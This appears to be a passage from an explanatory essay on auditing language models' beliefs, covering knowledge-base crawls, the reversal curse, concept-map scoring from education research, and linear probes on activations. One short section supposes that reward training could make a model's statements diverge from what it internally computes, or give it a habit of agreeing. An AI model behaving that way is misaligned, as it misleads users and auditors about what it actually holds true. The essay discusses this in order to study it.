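The improvement from 75.5% to 92.8% between the last two versions is partly due to a change in how the researchers checked the triples. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge could write its own web searches and saw a description of each subject, so it could identify which Munich a triple was about. In a second test without the descriptions, the share it rated true fell to 80% (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *GPTKB 2.0*). Some of the apparent errors in the older crawls are therefore probably true statements about a person or place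 that the judge couldn't identify. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these could bias the judge towards accepting the model's claims.

The choice of judge matters too. Hu and colleagues gave triples from GPTKB 2.0, without descriptions, to three models.

| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, with fixed searches | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
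| Claude Opus 4.7, writing its own searches | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing its own searches | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The judges roughly agree on how many triples are true but not on what is wrong with the rest. The automated check of GPTKB v1.5 also used a Llama model with fixed searches, so its estimate that 19.5% of triples are false may be too high for the same reason. The 14% found by people is a better estimate, though it comes from only 100 triples.

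A model can also raise its accuracy by asserting less. When Hu and colleagues compared candidate models for GPTKB 2.0, 86.5% of the triples from the small GPT-5-nano were rated true, compared with 83.5% of those from GPT-5.1. But GPT-5-nano typically gave 8 triples per entity, while GPT-5.1 gave 47.

### Marriages recorded in one direction

A crawl offers a simple test of consistency. If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, so every "spouse" triple should have a counterpart in the other direction. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples had one. In GPTKB v1.5, the share was 16% for spouses and only 23% for siblings, the most complete of the common symmetric relations.

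A missing triple is not a contradiction, so these figures don't necessarily show that the model is badly confused. The model left out Bob's marriage to Ann when asked for facts about Bob in general, but it was never asked whether the two were married. The crawl may also list Bob under two names or confuse him with someone else. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples that switch between real people and fictional characters. For example, the model names Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the title character in the musical *Hamilton*, but when the crawl reaches her name, it collects facts about the historical woman.

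Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts to find out how many the crawl had failed to collect. The model gave the expected name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and gave a false answer in the rest. If the sample is typical, asking for all the missing counterparts would raise the share of spouse links with a counterpart from 16% to only about 24%. So most of the gap comes from the model rather than from an incomplete crawl.

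Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", but they didn't test that. A person who has read that a film star married Bob Jones may be unable to say whom Bob Jones married when his name comes up alone, but would still agree that marriage goes both ways. Some of the original links may also be false, since about a quarter of all triples in the crawl failed verification, and a model that invented a marriage when asked about one person won't necessarily repeat it when asked about the supposed spouse.

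### The reversal curse

Researchers call this one-way recall the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, repeats the best-known example, which Berglund and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it replied that it didn't have that information.

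The problem is now much smaller in the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model could reproduce a fact given the text before it, then asked about the fact in both directions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A chain of thought reduced this gap from nine points to two. The models could also recognize answers that they often failed to produce. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the original for any of the 13 models, and it was easier for nine of them.

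Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, found the same difference in four smaller open models, using facts about parents and their children. The models rarely named the right child when given a parent. Seo and Lim then showed them a list of 64 possible children and measured, for each child, the probability the models gave the parent's name after the words "[child]'s parent is". The highest-scoring child was correct for 87.9% of parents. The figure was 74.6% when Seo and Lim scored the names in the other direction and corrected for how common each name was.

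The cause seems to be word order in the training data. Models learn to predict each word from the preceding ones, so a sentence that begins "Tom Cruise's mother is" trains them to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" next, but not to produce his name after hers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, the gap almost disappeared once the training data contained both orders, and concludes that the models did understand inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

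A model that can state a fact in both directions may still not hold a single belief about it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) overcame the reversal curse in small models by hiding words during training, so that the models had to predict the earlier name from the later one. They found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. If larger models work the same way, a developer who corrects a false belief in one direction may leave it intact in the other.

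The reversal curse explains many of the missing counterparts, but probably not all of them. GPT-5's nine-point gap is far smaller than the gap in the spouse triples. Obscurity must also contribute, since many of the missing triples begin with a famous person's little-known spouse. Calderon and colleagues found that models had much more trouble recalling facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages, even when they could reproduce those facts in context.

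An auditor can tell a failure of recall from a contradiction by putting both names in the question. If the model has output "Ann is married to Bob" and answers yes when asked whether Bob is married to Ann, the missing triple was only a failure of recall. If it answers no, it has contradicted itself. As with causal maps, the auditor should include some unrelated pairs as a control.

### Contradictions that the mapmaker adds

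Some of the strangest statements in GPTKB v1.5 come from the program that merged its relations, not from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues found that "founder", "author" and "abbreviation" appeared to be symmetric, though none of them is. The program had combined relations with similar names but opposite directions, such as "founder" and "founder of". Suppose the model gives two true triples, "Microsoft, founder, Bill Gates" and "Bill Gates, founder of, Microsoft". Merging turns the second into "Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft", which means that Microsoft founded Bill Gates. The program compares names by meaning, and a word like "of" reverses the direction but hardly changes the similarity score.

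Other apparent inconsistencies disappear when someone reads the triples. The relation "children" sometimes leads to a name and sometimes to a number. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a likely inconsistency in the model, but both are natural ways to complete the triple, since a person can have a child called Mary and also have three children.

GPTKB 2.0 reduces these faults without removing them. Hu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 98% of mergers between entities with the same name were correct, compared with 91% for entities with different names and 89% for relations. They also publish a record of how the system made each decision about an entity, including the candidates it considered. An auditor who finds a contradiction can therefore check whether GPT-5.1 generated both statements or GPT-5-mini wrongly merged two entities. With the older versions, the auditor would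 have to go back to the triples from before merging.

### What a crawl leaves out

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measured how much models leave out when given the GPTKB prompt. It compared the triples from 20 models with facts extracted from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web pages for each entity. No model's triples covered more than 35% of those facts. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, covered 26.4%, and the sources supported 67.1% of its triples. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most, 34.9%, but the sources supported only 39.3% of its triples.

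The models almost certainly encode more facts than this. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95 to 98% of the facts when given the preceding text. A gap in a crawl is thus much weaker evidence that a model lacks a fact than a gap in a small concept map. If an examiner supplies five concepts and asks for every link between them, the prompt at least includes both concepts in each pair. In a crawl, the model may have omitted a triple only because there were dozens of others to list, and a second request might have produced it.

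The method also restricts which subjects can appear. GPTKB queries the model only about named entities, and its prompt instructs the model to return an empty list for anything else. The false triple from the invented example, "antibiotic, treats, influenza", has a common noun as its subject, so the crawl would never elicit it. When Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 random entities from GPTKB v1.5 by field, 60% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts, 0.2% to science and none to health. The crawl therefore leaves out most general claims about how the world works, including nearly all of medicine, although it avoids the bias of the people who write a benchmark.

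An auditor who cares about medical advice could start from a list of diseases and drugs and change the prompt to accept common nouns. Crawls of a single field are practical. Hu and colleagues ran one on ancient Babylon and stopped it at 2,700 entities. But the auditor would again be choosing the subject, and the model would supply only the claims within it.

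## The view from education that a map is a test

GPTKB's findings depended on how many triples it suggested for each entity, which answers it followed up and who judged the results. Education researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, when they considered using concept maps to test students as well as teach them. *On Concept Maps as Potential “Authentic” Assessments in Science* (Shavelson, Lang and Lewin, 1994) lists seven choices that an examiner has to make, such as whether to supply the concepts and whether to allow more than one line between two of them. Even with only two options per choice, there are 2⁷ = 128 kinds of map. Researchers took all of them to show a student's "cognitive structure", or how the student relates concepts in memory. Shavelson and colleagues doubted that methods with different results could all measure the same thing, and found almost no studies that had checked.

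### What turns a map into a measurement

María Araceli Ruiz-Primo and Richard Shavelson, education researchers at Stanford University, worked out what a map needs before anyone can treat it as a test. Ruiz-Primo and Shavelson (1996), in *Problems and Issues in the Use of Concept Maps in Science Assessment*, named three parts:

- a *task* that gets students to show how they relate the concepts in a subject
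- a *response format*, such as a drawing on paper or a spoken answer
- a *scoring system* that lets examiners evaluate the map accurately and consistently.

The invented antibiotic map has a task (link five given concepts) and a response format (triples), but no scoring system. Link 5 is clearly a problem, but nobody has decided how much it should count against the four correct links, or whether the model should have said more about penicillin. Someone has to settle both questions before an auditor can rank two models by their maps.

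Tasks differ most in *directedness*, which is how much of the map the examiner, rather than the respondent, supplies. *On the Use of Concept Maps as an Assessment Tool in Science* (Ruiz-Primo, 2000) describes the tasks that the Stanford group studied. The table lists them from most to least directed.

| Task | Examiner supplies | Respondent supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the nodes | A finished map with some concepts missing, and a list of concepts to choose from | The place of each concept |
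| Fill in the lines | A finished map with some labels missing | The missing relations |
| Construct a map from given concepts | The concepts | Lines, labels and layout |
| Construct a map on a topic | The topic | Concepts, lines, labels and layout |

The systems in the previous two sections fit on the same scale. BeliefBank is more directed than anything in the table, since people chose every statement and Macaw only had to accept or reject it. GPTKB is near the undirected end, because its examiners supplied one entity and a prompt, and the model produced almost everything else.

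Both extremes have a weakness. Suppose a map contains the line "antibiotic has no effect on ___", and the only concepts listed are "virus" and "bacterium". A respondent who has already placed "bacterium" elsewhere gets "virus" right by elimination. A respondent with a blank page has to think of the link, but can also avoid the subject. Ruiz-Primo therefore expected different tasks to draw on different knowledge, and argued that researchers had to test whether the tasks' scores were interchangeable.

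### Building the map that earns full marks

The Stanford group scored students against a *criterion map*, an expert map that represents what a student should know. Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and Schultz (1997), in *On The Validity Of Concept Map-Base Assessment Interpretations*, explain how they built two of them for high-school chemistry:

1. They asked teachers and scientists for the most important concepts in a textbook chapter, compared the answers with their own reading of it, and settled on 17.
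2. Teachers, scientists and the researchers themselves drew maps.
3. The researchers kept the propositions that the maps had in common. Seventeen concepts make 136 pairs, of which 25 became "mandatory" links for atomic structure and 44 for ions, molecules and compounds.
4. They also graded the other possible links, so that a student could earn credit for a valid link that the criterion map lacked.

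The grades run from 0 to 4, and the researchers illustrate them with links between acids and compounds.

| Grade | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4 | Compounds that give off H⁺ when dissolved in water are acids |
| Good | 3 | Acids are examples of compounds |
| Poor | 2 | Compounds form acids |
| "Don't care" | 1 | Acids are a different concept from compounds |
| Inaccurate | 0 | Acids are made of compounds |

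Experts often disagree about how a subject fits together, but the method assumes that they agree. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, acknowledge that the same concepts can be related accurately in many ways, and that a different criterion map can lead to a different verdict on a student. Keeping only the links that all the experts share avoids choosing between them, but adding experts can only shorten the list. A criterion map also depends on a syllabus. The chemistry maps contained what students should know at that point in their course. A model has no course, so an auditor has to decide which links it should produce and defend that decision.

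### Three scores for the same map

With a criterion map in hand, the Stanford group calculated three scores:

salience = valid links drawn ÷ all links drawn

convergence = valid links drawn that are in the criterion map ÷ links in the criterion map

proposition accuracy = total points for all links drawn

Suppose a student draws 25 links, 19 of them valid, and the criterion map has 38. Salience is 19 ÷ 25 = .76. If all 19 valid links are in the criterion map, convergence is 19 ÷ 38 = .50. If eight of the 19 are excellent, seven good and four poor, proposition accuracy is (8 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (4 × 2) = 61, out of a maximum of 152 (four points for each link in the criterion map).

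Computer scientists call salience "precision" and convergence "recall", and the studies of models described earlier report both under other names. On the Asia test problem, 24% of GPT-3.5's causal links were correct, which is a salience score. GPT-5.4's triples covered 26.4% of facts from the web, which is a convergence score with web pages in place of experts.

Either score can mislead on its own. A student who draws only one obvious link has a salience of 1.00 and a convergence of at most 1 ÷ 38, or .03. A student who links every pair of concepts, with suitable labels, could reach a convergence of 1.00 no matter how many of the extra links are false.

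Ruiz-Primo recommends convergence for testing large numbers of students, because it takes less work than proposition accuracy and reflects differences between students better than salience. But an auditor looking for false beliefs needs salience, or better still the list of invalid links. False links don't lower convergence, and they don't lower proposition accuracy either, because an inaccurate link earns zero points instead of a penalty. The model in the invented example could add "antibiotic treats influenza" to a perfect map without lowering either score.

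### Letting students choose the concepts

In an early study that Ruiz-Primo describes, 40 chemistry students each drew three maps of ten concepts. The students chose most of the concepts for one map, and the researchers supplied a different set for each of the other two. Average scores were about the same for all three maps, which seemed to show that who chose the concepts made no difference.

But some students had chosen concepts such as "chemistry", which let them draw links like "a compound is a concept in chemistry". These links were accurate and earned points, though they showed little understanding of compounds. When the researchers removed the irrelevant concepts, average scores for chosen and supplied concepts differed significantly. A model that fills its map with safe generalities would earn points in the same way. Convergence would reveal this, but the researchers couldn't calculate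 it for the self-chosen maps because they couldn't determine how many links a student's own list should produce.

Students had similar average scores on the two supplied sets, although individual students did better on one or the other. The researchers had drawn both at random from a short list of closely related concepts. They suggest that any selection from such a list would have been informative, which may not be true of a broad subject like medicine.

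### The study of 152 students

Ruiz-Primo, Schultz and colleagues (1998), in *Comparison of the Reliability and Validity of Scores From Two Concept-Mapping Techniques*, tested whether the directedness of a mapping task changes how a student is assessed. They had 152 chemistry students construct a map from 20 supplied concepts. On a second occasion the students filled in missing concepts on a skeleton map, a copy of the criterion map with blanks, and on a third they filled in missing relations. The students also took a 30-question multiple-choice test.

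| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reliability of raters' scores for constructed maps | about .99 |
| Correlation between the two kinds of filled-in map | .56 |
| Correlation between constructed and filled-in maps, on average | .46 |

The correlation of .46 between the two tasks means that scores on one account for about a fifth of the variation in scores on the other (.46² = .21). The raters almost always agreed about how good a constructed map was, but a student who constructed a good map could easily have a mediocre filled-in map.

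Most students came close to full marks when they filled in a map, but the maps they constructed showed only partial knowledge of the same topic. A teacher who saw only the filled-in maps would have moved on to the next unit. The researchers' choice of blanks made little difference, but students found missing concepts easier to supply than missing relations.

Ruiz-Primo and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure different aspects of understanding, and that constructed maps reflect differences between students better. Other causes probably contributed to the low correlation. When most scores are near the maximum, there is little variation left for another score to match. Measurement error also lowers correlations, and a standard formula estimates how much:

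corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Ruiz-Primo reports a reliability of .71 for concepts and .85 for relations in the filled-in scores, based on how consistently students answered the different blanks. Using these figures and a reliability of .99 for the constructed maps, the corrected correlation is between .50 and .55, which is still low. However, the correction depends on the reliabilities being accurate, and .99 measures only one kind of consistency.

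The order of the tasks may matter too. Every student built a map first and then saw a mostly complete one, so some may have learned from it. Ruiz-Primo found a hint of this, since one version of the missing-concepts map seemed to help students with one version of the missing-relations map. If a prompt includes part of a correct map, the model could likewise pick up some of the beliefs the prompt is supposed to reveal.

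### Where differences between scores come from

The Stanford group calculated reliability with *generalizability theory*, a method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The amount from each source is its *variance component*. If several raters score the same maps, scores can differ because some students know more, some raters are stricter, or a rater happens to like a particular map. Researchers can't separate the last source from random error, so they combine the two as the *residual*.

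Three raters scored the same third of the constructed maps. The variance component for persons was 290.54, and the residual was 10.92. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation that reflects real differences between students:

coefficient = persons ÷ (persons + residual ÷ number of raters)

For one rater, the coefficient is 290.54 ÷ 301.46 = .96. Averaging three raters divides the residual by three, to 3.64, and raises the coefficient to 290.54 ÷ 294.18 = .99. Students typically differed from the average by about 17 points (the square root of 290.54), and a single rater's error was about 3 points (the square root of 10.92).

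This version of the coefficient measures how well the scores rank students. It leaves out the raters' strictness, because a rater who deducts ten points from everyone doesn't change the order. An examiner who wants to know whether a student has reached a fixed standard has to add the rater component to the denominator. An auditor usually wants to know this too, since a regulator will care more about whether a model meets a standard than about how it ranks against other models.

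### Six ways to mark 63 maps

Raters don't always agree as well as they did at Stanford. In *Concept map assessment of classroom learning*, McClure, Sonak and Suen (1999) trained 63 education students for 90 minutes and had each draw a map of 20 concepts from a psychology course. Six pairs of graduate students then marked the maps, each pair using a different method. Half of the pairs also had a master map by the course's professor as a guide.

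| Method | Without master map | With master map |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic: one mark from 1 to 10 for the whole map | .67 | .36 |
| Relational: 0 to 3 points for each proposition | .51 | .76 |
| Structural: points for propositions, levels, cross-links and examples | .41 | .23 |

These are generalizability coefficients for one rater. For the best method, the student component was 80.83 and the residual 26.01, so the coefficient is 80.83 ÷ 106.84 = .76. The rater component was 38.81, and including it in the denominator would reduce the coefficient to .55. Even with this method, two raters would rank the students fairly similarly but could disagree about who had passed.

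McClure and colleagues think that judging one proposition at a time is easier than judging a whole map, so raters have enough attention left to consult the master map as well. This is plausible, but each method had only two raters, so one careless person could account for much of the difference between methods. The gap between .99 and .76 is probably mainly due to the Stanford raters having a written grade for each possible link, while McClure's had a page of instructions.

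A later study made a different recommendation, so no scoring method seems to be best for every purpose. *Assessing Conceptual Knowledge Using Three Concept Map Scoring Methods*, a 2016 study of 72 engineering students, compared maps from before and after a design course and found acceptable agreement between judges for all three methods. It recommends holistic marking if more than one judge is available, because this captured changes in the students' knowledge better than counting parts of the map.

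McClure and colleagues also measured how similar each map was to the professor's. For each concept, they divided the number of neighbors it had on both maps by the number it had on at least one, then averaged the results. On the invented map, "antibiotic" has four neighbors: penicillin, bacterium, virus and influenza. On a correct map without link 5, it has three of them, so the similarity for that concept is 3 ÷ 4 = .75. The measure ignores labels, so changing "antibiotic has no effect on virus" to "antibiotic kills virus" would leave it at .75. An auditor who compared two models' maps this way would miss the kind of error that most needs to be found.

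### The same people on a different day

A generalizability coefficient covers only the sources of error that the researchers varied. A study of medical trainees at the University of California, Davis, varied the occasion as well as the raters. Fifty-two senior residents and fourth-year medical students each drew a map of asthma and a map of diabetes in 2004, then drew both again on another occasion.

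Differences between trainees accounted for 40 to 44% of the variation in scores under three scoring systems that considered the quality of propositions, and for 10% under one that just counted them. Differences between raters contributed little. When the researchers analyzed each disease separately, 31 to 37% of the variation came from individual trainees doing better on one occasion than the other, with no pattern common to the group. They estimated that a trainee would need to draw maps on four or five occasions for the scores to be adequately reliable, and suspected that lack of practice was part of the reason.

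This matters for the 152 chemistry students, who constructed maps and filled in maps on different days. If the reliability of their constructed maps across days were .60 instead of .99, the corrected correlation between the two tasks would be between .64 and .70. Day-to-day variation might therefore explain a good part of what looked like a difference between two kinds of understanding, but the researchers would have needed to repeat each task to find out.

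Raters can affect scores more than they did at Davis. In *Generalisability theory analyses of concept mapping assessment scores*, another study of medical students, raters' strictness accounted for 10% of the variation in scores and their disagreements about particular students for 25%. Differences between students accounted for 47%, and the topic for 2%. The study suggests using three raters for two maps, or five for one. Because the two studies' results conflict, an auditor can't borrow a reliability figure from somebody else's maps, even when the subject and task look similar.

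### Does the layout matter?

In Novak's method, students put general concepts above specific ones. The Stanford group wondered whether this instruction shapes the map, especially in subjects with no natural hierarchy. In their 1997 study, 48 students mapped either atomic structure or the topic of ions, molecules and compounds. A physicist had drawn the first topic as a fairly strict hierarchy, but a chemist had not drawn the second that way. Half the students in each class had to draw a hierarchy, and the rest could arrange the concepts as they liked.

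| Topic | Convergence, hierarchy required | Convergence, free layout |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic structure | .51 | .54 |
| Ions, molecules and compounds | .23 | .23 |

The instruction made no significant difference to any score. With only 12 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counts as a hierarchy. None of the best students' maps met a strict definition, in which one concept is at the top and every other concept has exactly one above it. But all of them met a looser definition, because 79 to 89% of their links connected a broader concept to a narrower one. The researchers concluded that they couldn't give a final answer.

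The result is mildly reassuring for work with language models. A list of triples discards the map's layout, but nothing in this study suggests that the layout added much information to the links.

### What people do while they draw

Scores can't show whether a student reasoned about the concepts or matched words to gaps. In *On the Validity of Cognitive Interpretations of Scores From Alternative Concept-Mapping Techniques*, Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and colleagues (2001) had six students and two teachers think aloud while constructing a map, filling in 12 missing concepts, and filling in 12 missing relations. The researchers coded the 24 transcripts for explanations, conceptual errors, and remarks in which people checked their own progress.

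People explained more and voiced more conceptual errors when they constructed a map. The teachers and stronger students gave more explanations and made fewer errors than the weaker students. The researchers took this as evidence that constructing a map draws on understanding, and they judged filling in concepts the least valid of the three tasks. If a directed task prevents an error, the examiner never sees it, which supports using constructed maps in an audit.

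Earlier research had found that experts plan ahead and monitor their work, but hardly anyone in this study announced a plan, and those who checked themselves more often scored lower. Scores for filling in relations correlated at .89 with scores for constructed maps, far above the average of .46 between constructed and filled-in maps in the large study of 152 students. The larger study's figure deserves more weight, because with only eight people, two of them teachers, one or two strong performances can produce a correlation as high as .89.

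### Automated scoring

A language model can mark thousands of propositions overnight, and the GPTKB group already uses models as judges. Evidence from student writing suggests caution. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models score 67 Italian psychology essays three times each on four criteria. The models' scores diverged systematically. The models tended to score coherence too generously and were inconsistent on criteria that depended on the assignment's context. The five included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now old.

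*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports a more specific bias. Models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini scored German students' explanations of a physics problem about a spacewalk, using the same scheme as human experts. Each model scored every answer ten times to allow for random variation between runs, but repetition can't remove a consistent tendency to mark clumsy writers down.

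This bias should be smaller for maps, because triples contain little prose that could be clumsy. McClure and colleagues made a similar argument for students, since drawing a labeled line takes less skill than writing an essay. A different risk arises when one model judges another's map, because both may have learned the same falsehood from similar training data. If the judge also believes that antibiotics treat influenza, it will mark link 5 as valid every time, and this consistency will look like reliability. If human experts grade the possible links in advance, as in the Stanford group's work, the judge only has to recognize when two phrases mean the same thing.

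### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing when

Even a perfect score on a perfectly reliable map would cover only part of what a student can do. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo divide knowledge of science into three types:

- *Propositional* or *declarative* knowledge is knowing that something is true, such as that a virus causes influenza.
- *Procedural* knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as how to test a patient for influenza.
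- *Strategic* knowledge is knowing which knowledge applies, when and why, such as when a fever calls for that test.

Concept maps measure the first type, especially how well a person has organized it. Multiple-choice tests also measure declarative knowledge, but as separate facts. In the Stanford studies, map and multiple-choice scores were moderately correlated, with averages of .57 in the study of chosen concepts and .31 in the study of hierarchies. The researchers infer that the two tests measure overlapping but different things. But Ruiz-Primo writes that, besides maps, students need a chance to show that they can apply what they know.

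For that purpose the group used practical tasks. In one, students received bags of mixed household powders and had to identify the contents with iodine, vinegar and other tests. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo report that scores on written questions about such an investigation correlated at less than .30 with scores from direct observation of students doing it. Scores from notebooks and computer simulations, in which students carried out the steps, correlated with the observation scores at about .50. Results vary so much from one practical task to another that a student may need between 8 and 23 of them for a reliable score.

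A model that draws a flawless map of antibiotics might likewise fail to recognize influenza from a patient's description, or give in when the patient insists on penicillin.

### Which lessons apply to language models

Auditors can easily adopt the Stanford group's main recommendation, which is to have students construct maps from concepts that the examiner supplies. The group favors these maps because they are open enough to reveal errors and similar enough to compare. An auditor who gives two models the same concepts and grades the possible links beforehand can compare the models on salience and convergence without deciding afterwards what should have counted. The studies also show that high agreement between judges on one task doesn't mean another task would give the same verdict.

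Other findings depend on traits of students that models may not share. High-school students needed about 50 minutes of training before they could draw usable maps, and the medical trainees may have needed more. A model can follow a short description of the format, though an examiner should first confirm this on a topic where the model's knowledge isn't in doubt. Students also get tired and remember the map they drew last week. A model in a fresh session doesn't get tired and, unless the developer has given it a memory, doesn't remember earlier maps, so an examiner can cheaply repeat a task a hundred times and treat the runs as independent.

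The problem of effort is harder to dismiss. A bored student leaves out links, which a teacher may mistake for ignorance. Models also leave things out, for example because the prompt suggests a length or because of a habit from training. In the tests for GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5-nano produced much shorter lists than GPT-5.1, but this by itself doesn't show how much less it had learned. The examiner can set the number of links or ask about every pair of concepts, but both make the task more directed.

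The generalizability coefficient needs the most care, because it depends on who takes the test. The Stanford figure of .96 for one rater came from a group of students who varied widely. If the residual stayed at 10.92 but the respondents were so alike that the component for persons was also 10.92, the coefficient would fall to .50, even though the raters were just as accurate. Five leading models with similar training might produce such a result. An auditor with a single model has no group to compare it with, so it is more useful to check whether the same links appear across runs and prompts. The method can do this if the auditor treats links, rather than students, as the things being measured.

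Education researchers never settled whether people can report how their own knowledge is connected. Shavelson and colleagues mention other researchers who thought people are unaware of these connections and who preferred indirect methods. Those researchers asked students to rate how similar two concepts were, or to give the first words that came to mind, and inferred the connections from the answers.

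## The case for reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can record every number an open language model computes while answering, which is a more direct way to study its beliefs than similarity ratings or word associations. Some of them think an auditor should read the model's beliefs from these activations, and that anything the model writes, whether a map or prose, is a poor substitute.

The best argument for this view is that developers train models by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders approve of, and the graders usually see only the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that this training could separate what a model says from what it computes. A belief map has the same problem, because its triples are also text the model produces. If training has given the model a habit of agreeing, it will accept false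 links as readily as false sentences.

### What a model can report about itself

This argument would be much weaker if models could inspect their own internal states and report them accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments that seemed to show that they can, and sets two conditions for genuine introspection. First, the model's report must depend on something in its internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second, the model must represent facts about its own representations, such as that it guessed an answer, and not merely use those representations to produce text.

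In one experiment, researchers gave models evidence that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly each model represented the two answers. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group for new cases. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42 to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which were right 50 to 57% of the time. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they consulted their own states.

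In another experiment, researchers altered a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt was strange, and four open models often reported tampering in those cases too.

These results give reason to be wary of asking a model how it works, but most of a belief map doesn't require that. A model can state that a virus causes influenza by processing a question about influenza, without examining itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system can answer "do I believe this?" simply by considering whether the claim is true, and they don't direct their critique at this route. An auditor who asks which of the model's beliefs led to an answer does need the model to introspect.

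Asking can also disturb what the auditor wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own states, such as how happy they were, from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and its reading after the question explained 13.6%. The question itself shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the last reply. Factual beliefs, unlike moods, should survive a question if the model's weights store them. But if an auditor wants to know what was active while a model advised a patient, asking for a map afterwards may not reveal it.

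### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a formula that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, usually for the last word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, sums the results, adds a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1.

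Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5 for "antibiotics treat influenza". With weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, so p = .71. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

Researchers train and test a probe in four steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
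2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations.
3. They adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights don't change.
4. They test the probe on statements that they didn't use in training, preferably of a different kind.

Researchers often measure the result by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If two true statements score .9 and .4 and two false ones score .6 and .2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is .75. Random scoring would give an AUC of .5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so a probe can have an AUC of 1 even if all its probabilities are far too high.

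### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained this way depends on the auditor's labels, which is awkward if the auditor doesn't know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It removes the average difference between the two sets, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes", and then looks for a probe that minimizes this quantity:

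loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that always outputs .5, which would meet that condition but be useless. Probabilities of .9 and .2 give a loss of .01 + .04 = .05, while .5 and .5 give 0 + .25 = .25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The method uses the same rule as the negation check by Li and colleagues, but applies it to find beliefs rather than test them.

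### The model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

The small model Qwen3-0.6B is an extreme case of activations containing more information than the answers do. Villuri and colleagues used 600 short arguments, made from 30 logical structures with 20 topics each. They showed the model each argument's premises twice, once with the valid conclusion and once with a conclusion they had made invalid by a single change, such as adding "not", and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

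Villuri and colleagues then trained probes on 29 of the structures and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every structure. The probes had an AUC of .964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. To check that the wording alone didn't reveal the answer, the researchers also tried to classify the conclusions without the model's activations.

| Basis for judging the conclusions | AUC |
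|---|---|
| The model's answers | .500 |
| A separate program that encodes the text | .642 |
| Overlap between words | .759 |
| How strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" | .887 |
| Probe on the activations | .964 |

The probes also did well (.897) on 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones. A method that only recognized words could not tell the two apart.

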